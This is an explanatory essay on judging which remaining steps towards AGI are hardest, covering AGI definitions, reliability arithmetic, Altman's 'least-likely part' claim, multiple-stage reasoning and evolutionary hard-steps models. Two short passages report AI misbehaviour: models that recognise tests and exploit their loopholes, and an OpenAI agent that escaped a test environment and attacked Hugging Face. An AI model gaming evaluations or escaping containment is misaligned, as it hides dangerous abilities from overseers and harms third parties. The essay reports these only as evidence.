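# How to judge which remaining steps in building advanced AI are the hardest

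## What it means for a remaining step to be hard

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have long aimed to build machines with the general mental abilities of a person, and several leading AI companies now describe that goal as close. People who build or study these systems disagree about what work remains and which part will be hardest. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", while others list abilities that are still missing. Both kinds of statement rank steps. A step is one problem that somebody must solve, or one ability that a system must gain, to reach the goal. Much of the disagreement arises because people have different goals in mind or mean different things by "hard".

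### How developers build current systems

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers start with a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, in which a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network. A language model, for example, has to predict the next word of a passage. When the prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that holds a broad store of information but isn't specialised for any particular task.

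Post-training then prepares the base model for use. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. This training also helps produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computing power on each question. Finally, engineers connect the model to software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, a store of notes and a computer to operate. The result is an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many actions with little supervision.

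Scaling means doing more of all this with known methods. Most of the earlier gains came from larger pretraining runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, more of the gains have come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. The resulting abilities are "jagged". In early 2026, for example, the leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture. A model's weights also usually stay fixed once training ends, so it does not learn lastingly from use. Continual learning, the ability to do so without losing what was learned before, often appears on lists of what is missing, including the one that Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* attributes to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

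### The goal decides what is on the list

The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do all the cognitive tasks people can. People don't agree on a more precise definition. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives another reason to be suspicious of such claims: performance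 on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the person making the claim usually chooses the tasks.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ in how wide a range of tasks the system must cover and how well it must do them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, while the first large language models covered a wide range but not very well. The "Levels of AGI" scheme of Morris and colleagues, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, rates the two separately. A general system is "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the scheme treats learning new skills as part of being general, while physical ability counts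 in a system's favour but isn't required. Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition, which appears in the collection in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), is much more demanding, requiring a system to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Someone who thinks that one step remains before "Competent" might count a dozen before a system meets Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition.

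*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the goal precise using tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including reasoning, memory, mathematics, vision and hearing. It excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how. The paper also defines other goals that could arrive before or after AGI. "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and development without people, and "Replacement AI" could do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Robotics is therefore not a required step to AGI under this definition, but it may well be the hardest step to Replacement AI. Recursive AI presumably doesn't need to keep a musical beat, though the paper includes that ability in its tests for AGI.

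Even people with nearly the same goal divide it differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten faculties, but it has separate entries for attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The paper predicts that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten would be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

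That expectation fits poorly with adding up scores. Hendrycks and colleagues give each ability ten points out of a hundred. On that scale GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%, though newer models have since overtaken both. A system with no lasting memory could score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit its use. The total doesn't show whether the last ten points would be harder or easier to get than the previous fifty.

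None of these lists includes alignment, which means making a system do what people intend and is a separate step from making it capable. Altman's example is social media feeds, whose algorithms are extremely good at predicting what will keep a person scrolling and use this against the person's own longer-term preferences. Making the algorithms better at this would make the feeds worse for users. Altman puts solving alignment first among the things still to do, so his remark about the least likely part can't be a claim about everything on the list. A developer might reach AGI, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, without solving alignment, but not without solving memory. Anyone who wants a system that people could safely live with has to put both on the list.

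### Five senses of "hard"

A step can be hard in the sense that nobody may ever manage it. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a statement inside a formal system that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement"). Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest replacing his conclusion with the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with them. If Lucas is right, this step is harder than every other, and there is no point asking what it would cost or how long it would take. If only the weaker claim is true, self-reference is an engineering problem and might rank among the easiest remaining steps.

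A step can be slow without being hard, and the longest step on the list can also be the one most likely to succeed. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip, took many engineers decades of work. Yet throughout that time, people could guess fairly well where chips would be in five years. Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of work "grind", which takes a lot of effort and money but which people are quite good at predicting.

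A step can be expensive even if it is quick and developers already know how to do it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, which is more than most universities can afford. But the pretraining run takes weeks or months, and the developers know beforehand how to do it.

The Riemann hypothesis is hard in a different way from that pretraining run. It is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was still open when Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of a problem that needs insight. A proof might cost no more than one mathematician's salary, so the pretraining run is much harder when measured by cost but easier when measured by the need for a new idea. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved. AI forecasters have a harder task, because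 the Riemann hypothesis at least has an exact statement, whereas if AI needs an insight, nobody can say for certain what that insight is about.

It can be unclear whether a step needs a new idea. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, while the total score doubled. Scaling doesn't seem to help with this step, though two models are thin evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the solution might be an added module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as experience comes in, and they point to an existing technique for it. If that worked, lasting memory would have needed only more work on known methods.

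The remaining sense concerns reliability, meaning how often a system succeeds at something it is able to do. Here the arithmetic is unkind. Suppose that an agent completes a task in 80% of attempts and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.99%. The chance that all eight succeed is 0.8⁸, about 17%. Someone who wants to know whether the system can do the task will call the step finished, and someone who wants to hand the task over will call it barely begun. To bring the chance of eight successes in a row up to 90%, the rate for a single attempt has to rise to about 98.7%. (Real attempts are not independent, because an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. This narrows the gap between the two figures without closing it.)

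*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while capability rose. The reliability gains were moderate on the τ-bench test and close to nil on GAIA. Larger models were generally better at judging their own chances of success and coping with changed conditions, but they were often less consistent from one attempt to the next. So even where scaling has completed a step in the sense that models can do the task, making them do it dependably may take separate work. How far this holds for models released since February 2026 is an open question.

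### Dependence, alternative routes and unnoticed steps

The steps on a list are generally not independent, and this affects the chance of completing them all. If three steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of completing all three is one in eight. If a single underlying ability brings all three with it, the chance is one in two. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sees language as this kind of ability. He suggests that it is an "AGI-complete" task, because predicting the next word well takes so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Human faculties are more separate, since people who lose language through brain damage can still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas sees no such clean division in language models.

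GPT-5's scores count against the strong form of this claim. The model got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, so language brought many other abilities with it, but not all of them. Agüera y Arcas could reply that models can call on other software to make up for their weaknesses.

That answer relies on an alternative route, the second thing that upsets a ranking. If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working and any one would be enough, the chance that at least one works is seven in eight. A step that looks very hard may therefore matter little if there is a way around it. Armstrong and Sotala apply this to insights. If several different ideas could each lead to AI, not knowing which one will come is less of a handicap, though they add that one would need good grounds for assuming so. They also mention scanning a human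 brain and simulating it on a computer, which would bypass most theories of intelligence. They consider this one of the few proposals with a convincing case that it mostly involves grind.

Workarounds are often only partial. Developers make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it a very long input, such as an entire codebase, to consult as it works. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". This one takes a lot of computation, and they judge that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Here too, whether developers can skip the memory step depends on the goal. Perhaps they can for an afternoon's programming, but it looks doubtful for a job that a person grows into over a year.

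Nobody has written down some of the remaining steps. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Building a test that a model doesn't recognise as one is now a step towards safe deployment. A list made when models could not tell the difference would have had little reason to include this step, even if some theorists had imagined the problem. Lists omit steps that nobody has noticed, but they also include steps that an unnoticed route would avoid. I know of no argument that these two errors cancel out, so I would widen the uncertainty in both directions.

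### Why the order matters

A forecast date for AGI depends on what kind of work the forecaster thinks is left. Armstrong and Sotala accept forecasts based on grind, or work that takes only effort, if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and they found that forecasters often hadn't shown this. In December 2025 Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026, Tom's Guide reports, he was saying 2028 or 2029. The weight the new date deserves depends largely on whether the problems he still lists need new ideas or only effort.

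Research budgets depend on the same judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the weakest ability limits the whole system, just as an engine is held back by its worst part. If so, further gains in mathematics would do little for a system that can't remember last week. But those gains may help more than they seem to if Agüera y Arcas is right about language.

For safety planning, the difficulty is timing. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Where the remaining steps are mostly expensive, data centres give some warning because they take time to build and are hard to hide. A missing idea could arrive next month or in thirty years, so safeguards against what it makes possible would have to be ready before anyone knew when it would arrive.

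## The argument that the least likely steps are already done

Altman's remark is a claim about order. In his view the work had an improbable part, and that part came first. He gives his reason in the same sentence: the insights that led to GPT-4 and o3 "were hard-won, but will take us very far". (o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI released after GPT-4.) Altman also expects the tools that already exist to help researchers find further insights and build better AI systems. Written out as an argument, this comes to roughly the following:

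1. Before anyone had them, the insights behind GPT-4 and o3 were unlikely to come.
2. These insights will carry developers most of the way to the goal.
3. Existing AI tools will help people find the insights that are still missing.
4. Therefore no part of the remaining work is as unlikely to succeed as the part that is done.

The goal in the essay is "digital superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability, which is further off than AGI under most definitions. The second premise is also somewhat stronger than what Altman wrote. He writes "very far", but an insight can take developers very far without giving them a step they need. He comes closer to "most of the way" near the end, where he writes that most of the path ahead "is now lit".

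The first premise needs more support than Altman gives it. "Hard-won" describes effort, and a discovery that took great effort may still have been likely if enough capable people were looking for it. Its likelihood also depends on the date. An insight with a 5% chance of arriving by 2023 might have had a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, and Altman doesn't say whether he means the insights were unlikely to arrive so soon or unlikely to arrive at all. He does name two jobs still ahead, solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, so the "part" he considers finished is presumably the hardest part of making systems capable.

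### Multiplying the steps that remain

Altman could be right that the least likely step is done, and the project as a whole could still be likely to fail. Suppose the finished step had a 5% chance of success, and four independent steps remain with a 50% chance each. The chance of completing all five steps was about 0.3% at the start. The chance of completing the remaining four is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, which is far better but still low.

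He might be using "part" more broadly, to compare everything that is done with everything that is left. That claim is also true in this example, but only just, since 5% is less than 6.25%. One more step at 50% would lower the chance of completing the rest to about 3% and make the claim false. If each remaining step had an 80% chance, the claim would become false only with fourteen or more steps. The number of remaining steps therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the hardest one, and the essay doesn't give that number.

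techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) quotes a Forbes profile in which Altman said that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then took this back a few days later. He said AGI would need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though he didn't think it needed a big one. If "a lot" means ten independent breakthroughs with an 80% chance each, the chance of getting them all is about 11%. At 90% each it is 35%, and at 95% each it is 60%. All three figures are consistent with his view that AGI doesn't need a big breakthrough.

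### Past success as evidence

These calculations assume that we learned nothing about the remaining steps from the finished ones. A defender of Altman could reject that assumption, which leads to a better argument than Altman's own. When people succeed at something that looked improbable, they may have been lucky, or the problem may have been easier than it looked. If it was easier, the other problems may be easier too.

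Imagine two possible worlds. In the easy world each step succeeds with a probability of 80%, and in the hard world with a probability of 20%. Someone who considers the two worlds equally likely gives the first step a 50% chance. Then three steps in a row succeed. The probability of this is 0.8³ = 0.512 in the easy world and 0.2³ = 0.008 in the hard one, so the odds on the easy world rise from 1:1 to 64:1. The chance that the next step succeeds is now

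(64 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 65 ≈ 79%.

The chance that the next four steps all succeed is about 40%, compared with 6.25% in the earlier example. The result doesn't depend much on the starting odds. A pessimist who began at ten to one against the easy world would end up giving the next step about a 72% chance of success.

This argument supports Altman's optimism about reaching the goal, but it removes his reason for calling the finished steps the least likely. The three successes improve the outlook because they suggest that the finished steps were never so improbable. In the easy world, those steps had the same 80% chance as the ones still to come.

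The argument also works only if the remaining steps resemble the finished ones. If the next step has nothing in common with the first three, its chance of success is still 50%. If there is an even chance that it resembles them, the figure is about 65%. The methods behind GPT-4 and o3 do well where developers have a clear signal of success, such as the actual next word of a text or a check on a mathematical answer. Alignment with what people want over the long term has no such signal. Lasting memory doesn't look much like the finished steps either, since GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

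Developers tend to complete the steps that suit their existing methods, so the remaining steps are disproportionately ones that don't. But some of them may need only more computing power or somebody to try them. And if AI tools help with the research, as Altman expects, later steps could be easier than earlier ones, even if they are different in kind.

The other weakness is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when people look only at the successes. A step that somebody completes goes on the list of achievements. A step that somebody attempts and fails to complete usually doesn't go on a list of failures, because people simply describe it as work that remains. In the two-world example one failure cancels one success. Three successes and three forgotten failures put the chance of the next step back at 50%, and with five forgotten failures it drops to about 24%. (The hard-steps model,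 which treats evolution as a run of improbable steps before a deadline, deals with an extreme case in which nobody is around to observe the failures.)

The history of AI also includes many failures. Mitchell (2021) recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that in 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the 1980s, companies and governments put large sums into expert systems, programs made of rules written by human specialists, but these broke down in situations the rules didn't cover. Several carmakers failed to deliver the self-driving cars they had promised for 2020.

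Failures are hard to count because an approach that fails at first may succeed later. Neural networks did well on simple examples in the 1980s and 1990s but didn't scale up to complex problems until after about 2010, when much larger datasets, faster chips and better training methods made it possible. Someone counting in 1995 would have recorded them as a failure, though they now count as a late success. Counting all attempts would probably put the chance that the next step succeeds below 79%, but there is no agreed way to count them.

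### The first-step fallacy

Some critics think the early successes may not count as evidence at all. The name "first-step fallacy" comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who set out his doubts about machine translation in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959). As Mitchell explains, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term for the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in true AI, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

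This is an extreme version of the worry about resemblance. A monkey's record of climbing three trees out of three has no bearing on rockets. Mitchell's examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody described as a step towards more general AI.

The usual reply is that progress on the actual goal differs from progress on a stand-in. Height above the ground is a poor stand-in for getting to the moon, but a rocket that has reached orbit has done part of what a moon landing requires, even if the landing turns out to be much harder. The monkey comparison fits Deep Blue well but GPT-3 badly. Playing better chess did not lead to a program that could do anything else, whereas GPT-3's successors use the same basic approach and can do a much wider range of the work that people do. The description that Mitchell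 criticised in 2021 therefore looks much more reasonable in 2026.

It can be hard to tell a goal from a stand-in, though, because people measure most AI progress with tests. Mitchell points out that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension" or "language understanding". By 2021, programs had beaten the human scores on several of these tests but were still far from having the general abilities the tests were named after. In many cases they had found shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the test that let a program answer correctly without having the skill.

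*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) calls this gap the "narrow and general dilemma": AI systems excel at particular tasks but cannot solve as broad a range of problems as people can. Whether better results mean progress towards general intelligence may differ from one ability to the next. GPT-5's improvement in mathematics looks like real progress towards the goal that Hendrycks and colleagues defined, but their total score was a poor measure of progress on memory.

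Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, use the term for something slightly different. In their version, the fallacy is to think that because recent progress has been surprisingly large, even greater progress must follow soon. They open with a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that by 2026 or 2027 AI systems would be better than almost all people at almost everything. They then make fun of the idea that language models can't do mathematics yet but will only get better. One example on their page dates from January 2025. Later that year GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues, so on this point the people who said "just wait" were right. (Amodei's own forecast still has more than a year to run.)

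Bergstrom and West also give specific reasons to expect trouble. One is model collapse. If developers train each new model on the output of the last, quality deteriorates, as it does in a photocopy of a photocopy. They expect this to become a serious problem as AI-written text fills the internet. It matters less if developers can make progress without fresh human writing, as they can in post-training when the reward comes from checking the answer.

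Their point about rare events is harder to answer. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who observes that a self-driving car with millions of miles of training can still hit an overturned lorry, while a person in a first driving lesson knows to stop. More training data helps with common situations but may do little for those that rarely appear in it.

Someone who treats further success as inevitable therefore commits the fallacy. But the weaker claim, that success makes further success more likely, can be sound, as the two-world calculation shows. Whether it is sound for AI depends on how much the next step has in common with the last.

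### The multiple-stage fallacy

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by dividing the future into so many steps that success looks nearly impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the clearest account of his example, the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance less than 2%.

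By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. With two left, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, implied about 75%.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky identifies several errors that can produce a result like this. The most important is misjudging conditional probabilities. The estimate for the fifth stage should assume that Trump has already won the first four, which would show that he is a much stronger candidate than Silver thought. Even people who know this rule find it hard to imagine how much four surprises would change their minds. They may also forget that a listed stage can turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. Finally, people are reluctant to give any stage a probability close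 to 100%, so each extra stage lowers the overall probability, and someone who wants a low result has a reason to add more stages.

The 6.25% in the earlier example has this form. Suppose the situation with an easy and a hard world is the true one, and no step has succeeded yet. The first step has a 50% chance. If it succeeds, the easy world becomes more likely, and the second step's chance rises to 68%. The third step's chance is 76% after two successes, and the fourth's is 79% after three. Multiplying these gives about a 21% chance that all four steps succeed. Someone who used 50% for every step would be too pessimistic by a factor of about three, even though 50% was a fair estimate for each step considered alone.

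Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, apply the method to AI and try to avoid these errors. They estimate the probability that AI able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less will be in large-scale use by 2043. Their estimates for ten conditions include 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16% for bringing running costs below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work, and 60% for cheap, capable robots. Others concern the supply of chips and electricity, regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression. Multiplying all ten estimates gives 0.4%.

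Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, but reply that they kept the steps general enough to cover different routes and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. Assuming earlier success didn't always raise an estimate, because they think governments are more likely to regulate, and rival states more likely to go to war, if AGI is visibly close. Readers of Yudkowsky's examples can easily overlook that success at one step can make a later step harder.

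Their table can also be used to test Altman's claim. If he is right that the scientific insights are essentially in hand, the algorithms and the faster learning can both be set to 100%, but this raises the total from 0.4% to only about 1.7%. The least likely condition in the table is low running cost, and Altman himself lists cheap superintelligence as work ahead. He expects its cost to fall towards the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centres. Setting low running cost to 100% as well brings the total to about 10%. Much of the remaining doubt has to do with how the goal is defined, since a single superhuman system that was enormously expensive to run might satisfy Altman's definition but not theirs.

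Critics of Yudkowsky accept that people make these mistakes but object to calling the method a fallacy. Yudkowsky had singled out the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had stated, and that he had hoped for a higher answer. He agrees that it is very hard to absorb a series of imagined surprises, and that this is a reason to trust such estimates less. But he thinks listing the steps still helps, because a person who guesses at a large uncertain event in one go has very little to work with. Businesses routinely use this method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he reports fairly good results.

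A commenter under Yudkowsky's post quoted a forecaster from the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting project, who had recalled in a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page that the project's best forecasters used the method all the time. Another commenter complained that the name conflates pointing out a particular error in someone's estimate with dismissing the estimate merely because it has several stages. Having several stages can't by itself make an estimate wrong, since multiplying conditional probabilities is the correct way to find the chance that several things all happen.

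In Kaufman's website example, a business can check its estimate for each step against thousands of visitors, but each step towards superintelligence happens only once. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that AGI forecasters have no stock of settled predictions to show whether they are calibrated, meaning that the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Nobody can therefore show that the 16% or the 60% in such a table is reliable.

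Optimists can misuse probabilities too. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse error, in which a person makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to a missing insight, each with a 20% chance of working, give an 89% chance that at least one works. If all ten depend on the same unproven idea, the chance can be as low as 20%.

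### What critics said to Altman

The first replies to the essay were mostly about Altman himself. According to Futurism's *Gary's Jawed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared him within hours to Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company collapsed after investigators found that its leaders had deceived investors. Altman answered that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit". The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* said more mildly that Altman is not a neutral observer and wrote the essay partly to persuade. This is a good reason not to accept the claim on his authority, though he knows about unpublished work that his critics haven't seen.

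In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts much of what Altman expects about capability. He objects that Altman's plan for safety amounts to "solve the alignment problem", without saying how or acknowledging that it might be hard. He also thinks the example of social media feeds makes the task look too easy, because companies already know how to build a feed that serves its users better and mostly choose not to. The forecaster Eli Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries that developers may be unable to give a superintelligent system any chosen goal. If Lifland is right, solving alignment, the first item on Altman's list, could be the least likely part of the work.

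Other critics doubt that existing insights will take developers far enough. In March 2026, Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quoted Altman as betting that researchers would find a new architecture, or basic network design, as great an improvement as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marcus called this a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. If AGI requires another advance of that size, a step comparable to the finished ones remains.

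A reader who had watched the whole interview disagreed with Marcus in the comments on his site. According to the reader, Altman said that AGI was less than two years away and would itself help find the new architecture. The words Marcus quotes fit this account better than they fit his headline, because Altman bets that a new architecture exists but doesn't say that AGI depends on it.

Altman has also changed the goal. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by* reports that in a December 2025 podcast he proposed that people agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and talk about superintelligence instead. By July 2026 he was saying that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses people and begins to improve itself.

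He said this days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the analyst Brian Jackson, who replied that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut it down.

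Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, deny that people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence, so they see no sense in asking how far along it machines are. This is an objection to talk of one level of intelligence, but it is a weaker objection to a list of steps, since a developer can name the tasks a system must do without ranking it against a person overall. They also argue that today's systems can't make themselves smarter. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards, and any lasting improvement would have required people to start another round of training.

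Altman may agree about that gap. The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman predicts next big AI breakthrough* (2025) reports that he named "infinite, perfect memory" as the advance he was most looking forward to, and that OpenAI was working towards it in 2026. He meant a system that remembers every detail of a user's life, which a large enough store of notes might achieve. Riemer and Peter have in mind a model that learns from its own experience, which would need more than stored notes.

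## What evolution and elapsed time can show about difficulty

The probabilities in a table like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's have no track record, because nobody has built a general intelligence. Evolution has produced one, though, and some stages took far longer than others. Several AI researchers have therefore used the length of each stage to judge how hard the corresponding ability will be to engineer.

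### Old abilities and recent ones

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used evolutionary time to judge difficulty in *Intelligence without Representation*, which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. In his timeline, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish about 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, primates 120 million and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. By these dates, 87% of the history of life had passed before the first insect appeared. Brooks concluded that reasoning, language and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and stay alive.

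Hans Moravec, also a roboticist, arrived at the same ranking in his book *Mind Children* (1988). *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quotes two key passages from the book. In one, Moravec observes that computers can reach adult level at draughts or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old is difficult or impossible. In the other, he explains that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". He argues that abstract thought only seems hard because people aren't yet good at it. The idea that what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse, is now usually called "Moravec's paradox".

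By this criterion, the longer evolution took to produce an ability, the harder it will be to build, so perception and movement rank as harder than reasoning.

Brooks also concluded that researchers should build complete creatures from the bottom up, starting with something like an insect. His robots had layers of simple circuits that responded directly to their sensors, with no internal model of the world. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, describes a robot that collects drink cans without a plan or any concept of a can. Its hand moves whenever the robot has stopped and its camera picks up a streak of red.

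Kirsh wrote his paper as a reply to Brooks, whose challenge he frames as the question of whether 97% of human activity is free of concepts and driven by mechanisms we share with insects. He concedes that people can walk or tie their shoelaces without reasoning, and that even a jigsaw puzzle is mostly a matter of looking for the right corner. But he isn't convinced that a robot that wanders, avoids obstacles and follows corridors is a step toward higher abilities. A concept, as Kirsh uses the word, lets a creature notice a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it. Someone with the concept of red can think about red apples and red paint, including ones that don't exist. Kirsh is certain that chimpanzees have this capacity and praying mantises don't, and he thinks a creature that gains it can do vastly more.

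This objection doesn't depend on the dates. Even if 97% of what people do is insect-like, the other 3% could contain most of the difficulty, because we can't infer much about how hard an ability is to build from how often people use it. Kirsh also doubts that conceptual thought is as rare or as slow as Brooks claimed. A person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and that choice must involve concepts of some kind.

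Brooks was wrong about the order in which abilities must be built, because language models have since learned to write and calculate without first learning to move around. His separate ranking of their difficulty holds up rather well, since fluent language arrived before a robot with the all-round physical competence of a small child.

### Why a short wait can hide a hard step

Brooks's argument assumes that a stage that took a billion years was hard and one that took a few million was easy. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter described a kind of process in which this inference fails. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) explains it using locks as an example.

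Someone has one hour to open five locks in a fixed order, by trial and error and without remembering which combinations have already failed. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. With no time limit they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone who tries this runs out of time. By my arithmetic about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. Suppose that we hear only about the successes. Hanson calculated how long each lock takes in those cases:

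| Lock | Average time with no limit (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Two dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Three dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| Four dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| Five dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left at the end | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times as hard as the four-dial lock, but in the successful attempts each takes about the same time to open. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that even a lock with an expected opening time of a million years would take about as long as the others in those attempts.

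Suppose a lock takes 100 hours to open on average, and each attempt is limited to one hour. The chance of opening it in any given minute is tiny and stays almost the same throughout the hour. Successful attempts are therefore about as likely to end in the first minute as in the last, and they take half an hour on average. If the lock took a million hours on average, far fewer attempts would succeed, but those that did would still take about half an hour. Once a lock is this hard, making it harder has almost no effect on when successful attempts open it. When an attempt succeeds at three hard locks in a row, the opening times fall like three random points in the part of the hour not spent on easy locks. These points divide that time into four stretches with the same average length, one for each hard lock and one left over at the end.

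Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, give the general formula. When the whole process succeeds in time, each hard step takes on average

(T − E) / (n + 1)

where T is the time available, E is the total time that the easy steps would take on average, and n is the number of hard steps. For the locks, T is 1 hour, E is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11 hours and n is 3, so the formula gives 0.89/4, or about 0.22 hours. Hanson's own figures differ slightly because the three-dial lock is a borderline case. The formula assumes that every hard step would normally take far longer than the time available and every easy step far less.

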